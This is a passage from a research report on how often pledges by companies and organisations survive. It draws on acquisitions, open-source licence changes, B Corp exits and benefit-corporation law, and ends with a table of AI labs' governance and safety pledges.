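All seven binding promises were unbroken after five years, compared with eight of the ten unenforceable independence pledges. These numbers are too small to show that enforcement helps. If it made no difference, both early breaches would still fall in the unenforceable group about a third of the time. The seven are also well-known deals rather than a sample drawn by a fixed rule, and adding Live Nation could make the record worse. For several of them, *kept* or *expired* means only that no authority has announced a breach.

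The unenforceable promises mostly failed between their fifth and tenth years, and four of the seven binding ones had ended before then. Binding promises may therefore have a good record largely because their terms were short. Only Ben & Jerry's has passed its tenth year with the promise still in force, so these cases cannot show whether enforcement would have prevented the later failures.

Selection is another explanation, because a buyer with lawyers will not sign an undertaking it expects to regret, and it can negotiate the wording until the terms are acceptable. Sky's headquarters were already in west London, and Microsoft only had to preserve existing links. Google could give up advertising based on Fitbit data and still gain a business in wearable devices. Arm fits least well, because it had to hire some 500 people in a year when its owner was trying to sell it. Google also made a real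 concession, because health data would be valuable to an advertising company.

The good record is probably due both to the promises' short terms and to buyers choosing which promises to make binding. Anyone negotiating with a buyer should therefore worry most about what the binding text leaves out. It is also informative if a buyer refuses to make a promise binding, since a willing buyer can do so within weeks, as SoftBank did in 2016. OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general also give an outside authority commitments it can check.

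The end date is then the most important part of the promise. Within about a year of their promises expiring, Arm had lost a fifth of its UK staff and Melrose had split up GKN, while MySQL remained free and Sky stayed where it was. Owners do not always reverse course when a promise expires, but keeping it once again depends on what suits them. An annual exit rate calculated while such promises are in force would therefore understate the rate in later years.

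## Founding pledges made without a change of owner

Most of the promises examined so far were made when a company was sold, so it is hard to tell how many failed because a new owner had taken over. A fairer test is a company that made a similar promise and did not change owners.

The best-known cases come from consumer websites and publishers of open-source software. Some of these companies made their promises years after they were founded, and one, the social network Ello, was later sold. Several cases are famous because the company broke its promise, so they can show how such promises fail but not how often.

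### Consumer websites

Google, which began selling advertisements in 2000, never made a founding promise not to carry them, though people often accuse it of abandoning one. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine "in the academic realm". They were making a forecast and arguing for university research, and did not say what a company of their own would do.

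Google's founders included the phrase "Don't be evil" in a letter to investors before the company's shares went on sale in 2004. The phrase is too vague to test, so Google broke no pledge in 2018 when it moved it from the opening of its code of conduct to the last line. The founders also wrote in the letter that Google did not accept payment for its search results "or for inclusion" in them, which is easier to check. In 2012 Google began charging shops to appear in its product search. This was arguably a breach, but not clearly one, because Google labelled the listings as sponsored and the founders had described only what Google did at the time.

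From December 2008, Facebook promised new users on its login page that "It's free and always will be", according to Gizmodo Australia. In August 2019 it replaced those words with "It's quick and easy" (McCarthy 2019, *What we know about the small change to Facebook's slogan*). Some people suspected that it was about to charge, but Proto Thema noted that a Facebook page about common myths still described the site as free. Since 2023 Facebook has sold Europeans a version without advertisements, while the version with advertisements has stayed free. The promise is coded as *kept*, although a strict coder could enter *amended* from 2019. It was easy to keep because Facebook sells advertising and earns more when more people join.

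Facebook's other promise required it to give up some control. In February 2009, after users protested against new terms of service, Mark Zuckerberg said they would be able to vote on future changes. The rules that followed required a vote on any proposal that drew more than 7,000 comments, and the result would be binding if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In late 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the system, arguing that it rewarded the number of comments rather than their quality. About 669,000 people voted, and 88 percent of them opposed the change. But Facebook had a billion users by then, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes. Facebook ended the system that December and rewrote its policies the following November without a vote.

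The promise is coded as *broken* in November 2013. Facebook did follow its own rules to the end, since the last vote fell far short of the threshold, and a lenient coder could object to the coding on that basis. But the threshold was so high that users could never have bound the company.

#### Promises in a charter

Ello attracted a rush of users in 2014 by presenting itself as an alternative to Facebook. That October it became a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as profit. It wrote into its charter that it would never make money from advertising or selling users' data, and that any buyer would have to accept the same terms. It also announced $5.5 million of new investment. Ello never became a serious rival to Facebook and turned itself into a site for artists. Talenthouse, a company that connects artists with brands, later bought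 it. The site went offline in 2023, and many artists lost work they had posted there.

Neither of Ello's owners is known to have sold advertising or data, so the promise is coded as *kept* until the closure. Ello had not promised to stay open, but the closure hurt its users more than a few advertisements would have.

Kickstarter, where people pay in advance for creative projects, became a benefit corporation in September 2015, six years after it launched. It promised in its charter to "never sell user data to third parties" and to give 5 percent of its after-tax profit to arts education and groups fighting inequality. Nobody has shown that it sold data, and this report codes the outcome after eleven years as *kept*. The company earns a fee from each successful project, so it has less reason to sell data than a free website would. Its donation also shrinks when its profits do.

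Wikipedia began in 2001 as a project of Bomis, a commercial website company. Many of Wikipedia's Spanish contributors left the next year after a suggestion that it might carry advertising. Bomis dropped the idea, and Wikipedia moved to a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, in 2003. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, later wrote in appeals for donations that advertising "doesn't belong here". Those words describe a policy, but the foundation also made a firm promise in its mission statement to keep its information available free of charge, "in perpetuity". Wikipedia still carries no advertising, and its information is still free.

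### Promises that a licence would not change

A software licence sets out what other people may do with the code. Under the Apache and BSD licences, anyone may use the code, change it and sell it, including as an online service. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, has approved all three but not the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL requires a company that sells the software as a service to also publish the programs it uses to run that service.

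A company can change a program's licence only for new versions. Users may keep the old versions and develop them separately under another name, which is called forking. This gives them a remedy that WhatsApp's users lacked, though maintaining a large program takes a lot of money and skilled people.

#### Elastic

Shay Banon released Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data, in 2010 and co-founded the company Elastic two years later. In February 2018 Elastic decided to publish the code of its paid add-ons under its own licence, which was not open source. In *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), Banon assured users that "We will remain an open source company" and that the existing Apache-licensed code would keep its licence.

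Elastic went further that April, writing that it had not changed the licence of any Apache code in four named products, "and we never will". AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* quotes this promise. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is a rival of Elastic, but Crate.io recalled the same promise in *CrateDB Doubling Down on Permissive Licensing and the Elasticsearch Lockdown*. Crate.io is a database company that had built its own product on Elastic's code.

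On 14 January 2021, less than three years later, Elastic announced that it was moving the Apache-licensed code of two of the four products, Elasticsearch and Kibana, to a dual licence that let users choose between Elastic's own licence and the SSPL. In Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II*, Banon argued that some cloud companies sold the software as a service without contributing to it, and that this took away money Elastic would have spent on development. He expected most users to notice no difference. Elastic confirmed in its *FAQ on 2021 License Change* that the two products were no longer open source.

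Banon also had a narrower complaint about the Elasticsearch name, which Amazon had used to sell a service since 2015. Amazon's chief technology officer had wrongly announced that service as a partnership. Elastic sued over the trademark in 2019. Banon told VentureBeat, in *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat, license switch*, that the case was moving too slowly and that changing the licence was a faster way to end the confusion. AWS replied, "We didn't make them do anything", and said Elastic simply wanted a bigger business. AWS started a fork, OpenSearch, and renamed its own service after it in September 2021.

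Elastic returned to an open licence only in August 2024, when it added the AGPL as a third option. Banon said the earlier licence change had been painful but "it worked", because Amazon was now fully invested in its fork (Elastic). If Amazon's use of the Elasticsearch name had been the only problem, Elastic could have returned much earlier, so competition from Amazon's service probably mattered at least as much.

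The promise is still *broken*, because Elastic said it would keep the Apache code under the Apache licence, and the AGPL carries conditions that Apache does not. Elastic also made a looser promise to remain an open-source company, which it broke for three and a half years and now keeps again. In ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*, Peter Zaitsev, whose company Percona sells services for open-source databases, asked whether Elastic would change the licence again when that suited it.

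#### Redis

Redis is a database that keeps data in memory so that programs can read it quickly. Salvatore Sanfilippo created it in 2009, and a company now also called Redis paid for much of the later work. In August 2018 the company restricted the licence of some add-ons, and many people believed that Redis itself was no longer open source. The company replied that the Redis licence "will always remain BSD" (Redis (2018)). Sanfilippo said the same on his personal site, antirez.

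The company changed the add-ons' licence twice more by 2022, according to openpath.quest's *Relicensing and Rug Pulls* (2024), while Redis itself stayed under BSD. On 20 March 2024, five years and seven months after the promise, the company dropped BSD for all future versions of Redis. Users of those versions had to choose between the SSPL and the company's own licence, and cloud companies that wanted to sell the new versions would normally have to pay. In its announcement, Redis (2024) said that most of its sales went through the largest cloud companies, which profited from its work. It also said that maintaining open and restricted editions side by side was slowing development.

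Microsoft accepted the new terms. Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a fork called Valkey, which joined the nonprofit Linux Foundation and had more than 700 contributors a year later (The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*).

In May 2025 the company added the AGPL as a licence option for Redis 8. Its chief executive wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025) that the earlier change "achieved our goal", because Amazon and Google now maintained their own version, Valkey, but had "hurt our relationship with the Redis community". The company had moved its add-ons away from the AGPL in 2018, partly because that licence did not stop cloud companies from selling them. That objection mattered less once the largest cloud companies had left for Valkey. Like Elastic, Redis returned to an open licence when doing so had become less of a commercial risk, and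 the original promise is still *broken*.

#### HashiCorp and MongoDB

HashiCorp makes Terraform, which companies use to set up servers and networks automatically. In August 2023 it moved future versions of its products from an open licence to the Business Source License, which bars competitors from using the code commercially until it becomes open four years later. HashiCorp had made a less prominent promise than Elastic or Redis. Edge (2023), in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*, found it in the agreement that outside programmers had to sign before contributing code. HashiCorp wrote in the introduction that the agreement would "ensure that our projects remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses". After changing the licence, it replaced "Free and Open Source licenses" with "source code-available licenses".

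The legal terms below that introduction had always let HashiCorp choose any licence, so contributors signed a document that both gave the assurance and allowed the company to withdraw it. The assurance is coded as *broken* because it was specific and people contributed work after reading it, though a lenient coder could treat it as an explanation and enter *no pledge*. HashiCorp's founders had also talked about their commitment to open source in an online video, which someone made private after Runtime's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL* linked to it.

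MongoDB, another database company, wrote the SSPL and adopted it in October 2018. Its earlier policy, as reproduced in BMC's *MongoDB License*, was to make sure that people who improved the database shared their improvements. MongoDB (2018) presented the SSPL as a clearer version of the AGPL for the cloud era, which critics disputed. The company does not seem to have promised that the licence would stay the same, so the change probably did not break a pledge.

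There seems to be no systematic count of how many companies have changed an open-source licence, or of how many had promised not to. When HashiCorp defended its own licence change, it listed eight other companies with similar restrictions, including Confluent, Sentry and Cockroach Labs. That list leaves out every company that kept its licence, so it cannot be used to calculate how often companies change them.

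### The pressure behind the changes

All four software companies complained that others were profiting from their work. Elastic, Redis and MongoDB mainly blamed large cloud companies, while HashiCorp praised its partnerships with those companies and blamed "other vendors". The firms that protested, such as Spacelift, Pulumi and env0, were far smaller than Amazon (InfoQ, 2023).

The complaint explains why a company would want to change its licence, but not why it had promised not to. Redis promised to keep the BSD licence in the same post in which it complained that cloud companies were taking advantage of open-source code. AWS reports that Elastic later added a note to its promise saying that "circumstances have changed", but the main circumstance, Amazon's service, was already about two and a half years old when Elastic wrote "never". Elastic's excuse has some merit, because Amazon did become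 a stronger competitor after 2018.

Elastic and Redis both made their promises while changing the terms for their add-ons. Elastic was publishing code that it had kept closed, while Redis was adding restrictions. Both told users that the core product's licence would stay the same, and both later changed it. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a promise that a company makes to reassure users during a licence change deserves some suspicion.

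The changes also tend to come soon after a company goes public. MongoDB changed its licence 12 months after its share offering, HashiCorp after 20 months and Elastic after 27. Facebook ended its user votes seven months after its offering. New shareholders expect growth, and MongoDB was losing money on annual revenue of about $113 million when it filed to go public (DBTA's *MongoDB Files for IPO and Reveals Its Official Strategy for Success*). HashiCorp cut about 8 percent of its staff two months before it announced the new licence.

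But Redis broke its promise even though it had never sold shares to the public, and Confluent changed its licence more than two years before its offering. A period long enough to include all these cases would cover much of any successful young company's life. A proper test of the idea would need to include software companies that went public without changing their licences.

### Legal form or lack of pressure

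Ordinary companies made all the broken promises below, while those in a charter or made by a nonprofit have held.

| Organisation | Form | Promise | Made | Code in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | company | Warning about advertising | 1998 | no pledge |
| Google | company | "Don't be evil" | by 2004 | no pledge |
| Facebook | company | Free for ever | December 2008 | kept |
| Facebook | company | Votes on policy changes | February 2009 | broken, November 2013 |
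| Elastic | company | Apache code keeps its licence | April 2018 | broken, early 2021 |
| Redis | company | Always BSD | August 2018 | broken, March 2024 |
| HashiCorp | company | Projects stay open source | by 2023 | broken, August 2023 |
| MongoDB | company | None found about its licence | – | no pledge |
| Ello | charter | No advertising or data sales | October 2014 | kept until closure in 2023 |
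| Kickstarter | charter | No sale of user data | September 2015 | kept |
| Wikipedia | nonprofit | Free of charge "in perpetuity" | 2000s | kept |

If legal form made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 14 chance that all four breaches fell among the five promises made by ordinary companies. The evidence that legal form matters is weaker than this figure suggests, because the three software companies were included in the table for having changed their licences.

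How each organization makes its money explains most of the table as well as its legal form does. ITPro's *HashiCorp prioritizes its business with BSL license switch* points out that foundations have sponsors or donors, whereas a company like HashiCorp depends on income from its products. Wikipedia raises enough from donations to do without advertising, and Kickstarter earns fees. Facebook kept the promise that suited its business and dropped the one that did not, though its legal form never changed. Founders also choose the legal form. Kickstarter's founders said they did not want to sell the company or take it public, so they might have kept their promise without a charter.

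Separating the two explanations requires a case in which an organisation was under pressure to break a promise but was restricted by its legal form. Ello comes close. It badly needed income and is not known to have sold advertising, but it may have had too few users to interest advertisers.

Open-source foundations are a better comparison. Edge argues that a company faces no legal obstacle to closing its code, while a charity such as the Python Software Foundation probably couldn't do so because of its public purpose. He puts trade associations, such as the Linux Foundation, in between. Linux itself is protected for a different reason, which is that its tens of thousands of contributors never signed over the right to change the licence, and nobody could realistically get them all to agree to a change.

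A dispute over the messaging software NATS tested this. Synadia, which employs most of the NATS developers, had placed the project with a branch of the Linux Foundation in 2018. In April 2025 it tried to take NATS back so that it could release future versions under the Business Source License. The foundation refused, and about a week later Synadia agreed that NATS would stay there under the Apache licence. Synadia had much the same commercial motive as HashiCorp, but it no longer controlled the project alone. It still owned the NATS trademarks until the settlement, so public criticism may have helped persuade it to back down as much as the foundation's legal position did.

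NATS is the best evidence here that legal form can matter when a company wants to change course, although it is only one case. It also suggests that promises are safer when an outside body can refuse a change, which a charter alone does not provide. Ello's and Kickstarter's shareholders could vote to change their charters, and the users those charters were meant to reassure had no vote.

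## Companies that gave up B Corp certification or benefit corporation status

Ello and Kickstarter became benefit corporations and wrote their promises into their charters. Thousands of other companies are benefit corporations, are certified as B Corps by the nonprofit B Lab, or both. Companies can give up either status, and B Lab's records show how many have given up certification. Those records cover far more companies than the acquisitions and founding pledges examined so far. Because certification comes up for renewal, the records can also be used to roughly estimate the share of companies that leave each year.

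### The certificate and the legal form

People often confuse B Corp certification with benefit corporation status because the names are similar. B Lab awards the certification, but a benefit corporation is a type of company under state law, and a company can become one without B Lab's approval.

*Losing Their Religion* (Cao, 2020), a doctoral thesis on why companies give up B Corp certification, describes how certification worked. A company had to score at least 80 out of 200 points on a questionnaire about its governance, workers, customers, community and environmental record. B Lab picked about one applicant in ten at random for a closer review. The company then signed an agreement and paid a yearly fee, which in 2020 ranged from $1,000 for the smallest firms to more than $50,000 for the largest. The certificate lasted two years, or three from July 2018, and the company had to repeat the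 assessment to renew it. A company that changed owners had to repeat the assessment within 90 days.

Benefit corporation status requires no minimum score and no renewal. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) reports that Maryland introduced the legal form in 2010, Delaware followed in 2013, and nearly 40 states had it by 2024. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) names at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or have an outside party check it.

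B Lab requires certified corporations to become benefit corporations if their state offers that legal form. They have until four years after the state's law takes effect or two years after their first certification, whichever is later.

A benefit corporation keeps its status until its shareholders vote to end it. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the shares to adopt or end the status, but in 2020 it reduced the threshold to a simple majority (Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier for*). Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020) notes that almost all the other states with such laws required two-thirds. The amendment's main purpose was to encourage more companies to adopt the status. Fisch and Solomon, two law professors, asked what value the form still had after the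 change, especially for companies listed on a stock exchange. A founder who holds most of the votes decides whether the company keeps the status, but after a listing that decision may pass to investors who never made the pledge.

A company can make benefit corporation status harder to give up by writing a higher voting threshold into its charter (Thomson Reuters, 2023). State law can also make it harder. In Minnesota, shareholders who object can make the company buy their shares at fair value, and a company that gives up the status can't regain it for three years (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Statutes 2025*, 2025).

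### How many companies have given up the certificate

*Durability of the B Corp Certification* (Steiner, Faifman and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest count. Of 7,598 companies that B Lab certified from 2007 to 2022, 1,849 were no longer certified at the end of 2022. About 70 percent of those were still in business, 25 percent had closed, and 5 percent had merged or reorganised. So about 17 percent of all the certified companies had left and were still trading, and 6 percent had left and closed. The 17 percent probably slightly understates the share of companies that chose to leave, because a company that left in 2012 and failed in 2018 counts as closed.

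Other researchers have produced different shares:

| Count | Companies | Up to | Share that had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues | 7,598 worldwide | end of 2022 | 24% |
| Kim | 4,061 worldwide | early 2020 | 24% |
| Cao | 2,025 in the US | end of 2019 | 39% |

*Certified corporate social responsibility?* (Kim, 2021) used the same public B Lab data as Steiner and colleagues, which partly explains why the two shares agree. These shares do not establish that about a quarter of certified companies eventually leave.

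#### Why 24 percent is too low

The overall departure rate of 24 percent is low partly because nearly half the companies had joined too recently to face a renewal. Cao reports that the public data for December 2019 listed about 3,930 companies that had ever held a certificate. By the end of 2022 there were 7,598. Certificates last three years, so hardly any of the companies that joined in between had reached their first renewal. If all 1,849 leavers came from the older group, 47 percent of that group had left. The true figure is somewhat lower, because a few newcomers will have closed or dropped out early.

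The public data also leave out many early members. Steiner and colleagues found 44 companies certified in 2007, but B Lab's January 2008 list of founding members has 82. Until February 2019 the public file listed only current members, and B Lab never fully restored those that had already left. Cao rebuilt the American list from archived web pages, old reports and other researchers' copies, and found 2,025 companies, compared with 1,749 in the official file. He assumed that the companies missing from B Lab's file had left, which is probably right for most of them, but any mistakes would make his 39 percent too high.

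#### A yearly exit rate

Ideally we would follow each year's new members separately. Steiner and colleagues chart how many from each year were still certified, but do not give the underlying numbers. Three other calculations give an approximate rate.

The simplest estimate follows a fixed group of companies. Cao and two colleagues found that 34 percent of the B Corps listed in April 2014 were no longer on the list by January 2017, which is 14 percent a year. Every company in the group would have come up for renewal in that time, so newcomers can't distort the result.

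The second estimate uses the two worldwide counts. Kim's share implies that about 960 companies had left and 3,100 were still members in early 2020. Steiner and colleagues counted about 890 more departures by the end of 2022. If all of those companies came from the 3,100, the departure rate would be 11 percent a year.

The third estimate uses Cao's renewal records. He reports that 22 percent of 3,643 certification periods ended with the company leaving, but more than 1,200 of those periods were still running when his data ended. In the rest, companies renewed 1,617 times and left 792 times, so they left at about one in three renewal decisions. If a typical period lasted two and a quarter years, the exit rate was about 16 percent a year.

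| Method | Exit rate per year | Still certified after 5 years | Still certified after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide counts, 2020–2022 | 11% | 56% | 31% |
| Fixed group, 2014–2017 | 14% | 47% | 22% |
| US renewals to 2019 | 16% | 42% | 17% |

The lower rate in the most recent years fits Steiner and colleagues' finding that exits have declined, although the change to a three-year certificate also meant fewer renewals came due. Excluding companies that had closed or merged lowers the range to between 8 and 11 percent a year.

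The ten-year figures are less reliable than the five-year ones because the rate at which companies leave may fall as they age. Kim found that companies were likely to renew, especially after their third renewal, and suggested that the process becomes routine. But Cao found no clear effect of earlier renewals once he allowed for size, ownership and other differences. The companies that reach a fourth renewal may have been more committed or better organised from the start.

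### Why companies leave

Of the characteristics Cao examined, a change of owner had by far the largest effect, multiplying the odds of leaving by 19. For a company that otherwise had a 22 percent chance of leaving, that would raise the chance to about 84 percent. The estimate is imprecise because only about 1 percent of his records involved a change of owner. Part of the effect may also come from B Lab's rule that a new owner must recertify within 90 days, when it has a lot of other paperwork to complete. Some companies do stay after a sale, such as IceStone, which kept its certificate after its founders sold it in 2011.

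Companies with ten times the sales of others had about 22 percent lower odds of leaving. Companies owned mostly by women had about half the odds of other companies. The founding members of 2007 had just over a third of the odds of other companies, perhaps because they had joined before the certificate could do much for their sales. Companies in states or industries with many other B Corps were more likely to leave, which Cao attributes to the certificate making them stand out less. He found no sign that companies copied others that left, though he had expected them to.

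Cost and effort matter most to small companies. A firm with $150,000 in sales would have paid at least 0.7 percent of that in fees, plus staff time. Kim found that most of the companies that left had fewer than ten employees. In early results from a study of 1,272 companies, reported in Birkbeck's *Are you truly sustainable?*, Silvia Blasi and Silvia Rita Sedita also found that small companies were especially likely to leave. They list high costs, little financial return and a complicated process as the main explanations in earlier research.

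It is harder to tell how many companies left by choice and how many would have failed the assessment. Peprah and Baker (2025) tried to separate the two groups in *An Exploratory Analysis of B-Corp Decertification Patterns*. They found that companies with at least three successful certifications were more likely to leave voluntarily, while those with fewer may have lacked the knowledge or capacity to continue. Scores can't fully settle the question, because a company that expects to fail can avoid a failing score by not applying. B Lab also made the assessment harder with each version. The average score fell from 115 under the second version to 91 under the sixth, closer to the pass mark of 80, although newer applicants may also have been weaker.

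### Etsy and Dr. Bronner's

Companies can often leave B Corp certification without breaking a pledge, because the certificate covers a fixed period. A company that meets the terms until that period ends and then stops is coded *expired*. It is coded *broken* only if it had also publicly promised to stay certified.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corp in May 2012 and went public in April 2015. Because Etsy was a Delaware company, B Lab's rules required it to become a public benefit corporation by August 2017. The change needed approval from holders of two-thirds of its shares. B Lab offered to extend the deadline to the end of 2019. Under pressure from investors, Etsy changed chief executives and cut jobs in 2017. That November, it announced that it would keep its existing corporate structure and give up its certification.

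Etsy knew about the condition and accepted the consequence of not meeting it, so the case is best coded as *expired*. A strict coder could argue that Etsy had agreed to convert and did not, which would make the case *broken*. Either way, customers who trusted the certificate had reason to be disappointed. Etsy kept the certificate while it required mainly fees and paperwork, and gave it up when keeping it meant changing its directors' duties to shareholders.

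Dr. Bronner's, an American soap maker, left for the opposite reason. In February 2025 it announced that it would not renew its certification, although it described itself as the highest-scoring B Corp. It objected to sharing a logo with large multinationals, naming Nespresso and Unilever's Australian arm, both certified in 2022, and Nestlé Health Science, certified in 2023. It had campaigned for years to require such companies to have credible outside bodies certify all their major supply chains.

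Any company that leaves can claim that the standard is too weak, so the claim needs checking. Dr. Bronner's claim is more credible because the company could easily have renewed its certification. It also began removing the logo at once, although it had paid its fee until September, according to Modern Retail's *As Dr. Bronner’s drops its B Corp status, brands weigh the pros* (2025). Nothing suggests that it lowered its own standards afterwards. A register of companies that left would still list it beside Etsy, without showing how their exits differed.

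B Lab had already lost more than 1,800 members by the end of 2022. Most companies leave by not renewing their certification, which few journalists notice. Public resignations on principle may be rare, and Modern Retail called the decision a "rare move".

### The new standards

B Lab has since replaced the points system. Under the old rules, a company could make up for a weak environmental record with a good score on something else. From 2026 it must meet minimum requirements in seven areas, according to the BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*. Footwear Magazine's *B Lab Says the New B Corp Standards Are Its Biggest Shift* reports that failing in one area can disqualify an applicant, and that more than 10,000 companies are certified. B Lab has also introduced a new auditing process and extended the certification period to five years. It told companies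 affected by new European consumer rules to prepare to recertify by September 2026.

In April, Scott (2026) warned in *UK firms could be decertified in B Corp standards overhaul* that some British companies could lose their certificates. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of the companies that have failed the new requirements or decided not to try to meet them. The number could be large, since many members passed under the old system by offsetting weak areas with strong ones. Such exits would be poor evidence of broken commitments, because a company could behave exactly as it did in 2023 and still lose its certificate under B Lab's new rules.

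The longer certification period will also make exits harder to measure. A company certified in late 2026 won't need a new certificate until 2031, so an exit rate calculated in 2029 will probably be very low, for the same reason that the 24 percent was too low.

### Giving up the legal form

No one seems to have counted how many companies have dropped benefit corporation status, either overall or among listed or venture-backed companies. Even the number of benefit corporations is uncertain, because some state registries lack accurate counts. Chen and Mezzanotti identified more than 6,000 registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1 percent of the corporations formed there since 2013. To calculate an exit rate, someone would have to search each company's filings for a vote to change its charter and separate those votes from mergers and closures.

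Companies probably give up benefit corporation status less often than B Corp certification, because the legal status continues unless shareholders act to end it, whereas the certification lapses unless the company renews it. A company that has lost interest in its public benefit can leave the words in its charter. Low exit figures, if anyone produced them, might therefore show only that the status is easy to keep.

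#### What investors think of it

Investors do not seem to avoid the legal form so far, though they could be the main threat to it. Chen and Mezzanotti found that 11.2 percent of Delaware PBC start-ups raised venture capital within three years of their founding, compared with 5.6 percent of start-ups in general. They also found that, among companies that adopted the form later and raised venture capital at some point, nearly 80 percent converted after the first investment, when the investors could usually have vetoed the change. Veeva Systems and United Therapeutics became the first two major public companies to convert, in 2020 and 2021.

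Chen and Mezzanotti think that the PBC form helps founders with a social aim find investors who share it. Funds with stated social goals invested in PBCs more often, and investment fell in states that restricted public pension funds from considering such goals. But investors may also accept the status because it matters little to them. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?*, concluded that it may be a secondary factor in venture investors' decisions. Each explanation could be true of some investors. Neither explanation is evidence of how investors vote once the public benefit starts to reduce their returns, and whether a company gives up the status depends on those votes.

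#### How rarely anyone enforces the duty

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting their duty to balance its different interests, which excludes customers, employees and the people meant to receive the public benefit. The shareholders who sue must normally hold at least 2 percent of the shares. According to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, no court had ruled directly on these duties until 29 July 2026, almost 13 years after Delaware first allowed such companies.

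Even that case was mainly about money. Wachtell Lipton (2026) identifies the company as MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Its board had approved a financing deal that could raise two investors' combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders complained that the directors had not properly checked whether someone else would offer better terms. They did not claim that the board had neglected the public benefit.

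The court dismissed the case. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must try to get the best value for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance that value against the public benefit and the interests of others. It also applied a standard favorable to directors, under which PBC directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

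The ruling helps directors who want to turn down a profitable offer for the sake of the company's mission. It gives shareholders little power over directors who want to accept one, since a decision in favour of profit could pass the same easy test. The head of Cadence OTC, a contraceptives company that chose benefit corporation status over B Corp certification, told Modern Retail that certification offers no legal protection. She was right, but benefit corporation status also offers limited protection, because it commits a company only to a way of making decisions and a majority of shareholders can usually vote to end it.

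### How far these companies resemble AI labs

The typical B Corp is a very small business. B Lab told the BBC that more than 96 percent of its members were small or medium-sized, and Steiner and colleagues found that service companies such as consultancies and law firms were the largest group. A typical company in Cao's data had annual sales of about $500,000. Chen and Mezzanotti put the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI labs that are public benefit corporations, at more than $1.8 trillion in June 2026. Fees and long questionnaires seem to explain many of the exits, but a lab of that size would not drop a commitment over either.

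Cao's finding that larger companies leave less often is no reason to expect labs to be more reliable. B Lab's fees take up a smaller share of sales as a company grows, but a promise not to sell a product or use certain data can become more expensive, as it did for WhatsApp. Labs could therefore become more likely to break their promises as they grow.

The exit rate of 11 to 16 percent a year is also for a commitment that ends unless the company renews it, while most company pledges stay in place until someone withdraws them. The rate is a better, though still loose, guide to promises that a lab must keep acting on, such as publishing a safety report every year, because busy or indifferent managers can break those by doing nothing.

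Cao's result on ownership is more useful, since it agrees with the acquisition cases and doesn't depend on fees. Very few labs have been sold outright, but a large new investor or a share offering can also change who controls a lab. Among the B Corps, the closest match to the labs is Etsy, a fast-growing technology company that gave up a social commitment 31 months after its share offering, when keeping the commitment would have required its new shareholders' consent.

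## How AI labs' own pledges have fared so far

Like Etsy, the leading AI labs made social commitments early and then took on large investors. The table covers their best-known promises, plus two by Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs use. These promises were not selected by a fixed rule, so their results are not base rates. The last column shows how a stricter or more lenient coder could reasonably code each promise.

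| Company | Promise | Made | Code in October 2026 | Other code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ethics board for DeepMind | January 2014 | no pledge | broken |
| OpenAI | Research without a need for financial return | December 2015 | no pledge | broken, March 2019 |
| OpenAI | Help a careful rival that is close to success | April 2018 | untested | – |
| Google | No AI for weapons | June 2018 | amended, February 2025 | broken |
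| OpenAI | Limit on investors' returns | March 2019 | broken, October 2025 | amended |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit keeps control | March 2019 | kept | – |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | 2021 | kept | – |
| xAI | Benefit corporation | 2023 | amended, May 2024 | broken |
| OpenAI | A fifth of its computing power for safety research | July 2023 | broken, May 2024 | kept |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | amended, February 2026 | broken |
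| OpenAI | No release of models that remain high-risk | December 2023 | amended, April 2025 | kept |
| OpenAI | Advertising only as "a last resort" | May 2024 | no pledge | – |
| xAI | Final safety policy within three months | February 2025 | broken, May 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Sabotage reports on stronger models | November 2025 | kept | – |
| Nvidia | Slurm stays open source | December 2025 | kept | – |
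| OpenAI | Advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers | January 2026 | kept | – |
| Anthropic | No advertising in Claude | February 2026 | kept | – |
| Nvidia | Hugging Face stays open | September 2026 | untested | – |

Seven of the fifteen pledges are less than three years old, and four of the six that companies have kept are less than a year old. Right-censoring therefore matters more here than in any earlier table, because pledges counted as kept could still be broken. Of the eight older pledges, one is untested and only two of the other seven still stand. That looks worse than the acquisition record, but a list of well-known promises probably includes too many that failed.

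### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wrote that they wanted AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They stated this as an aim and did not promise never to take investors. Someone who codes pledges strictly could still mark this one as broken from March 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a return.

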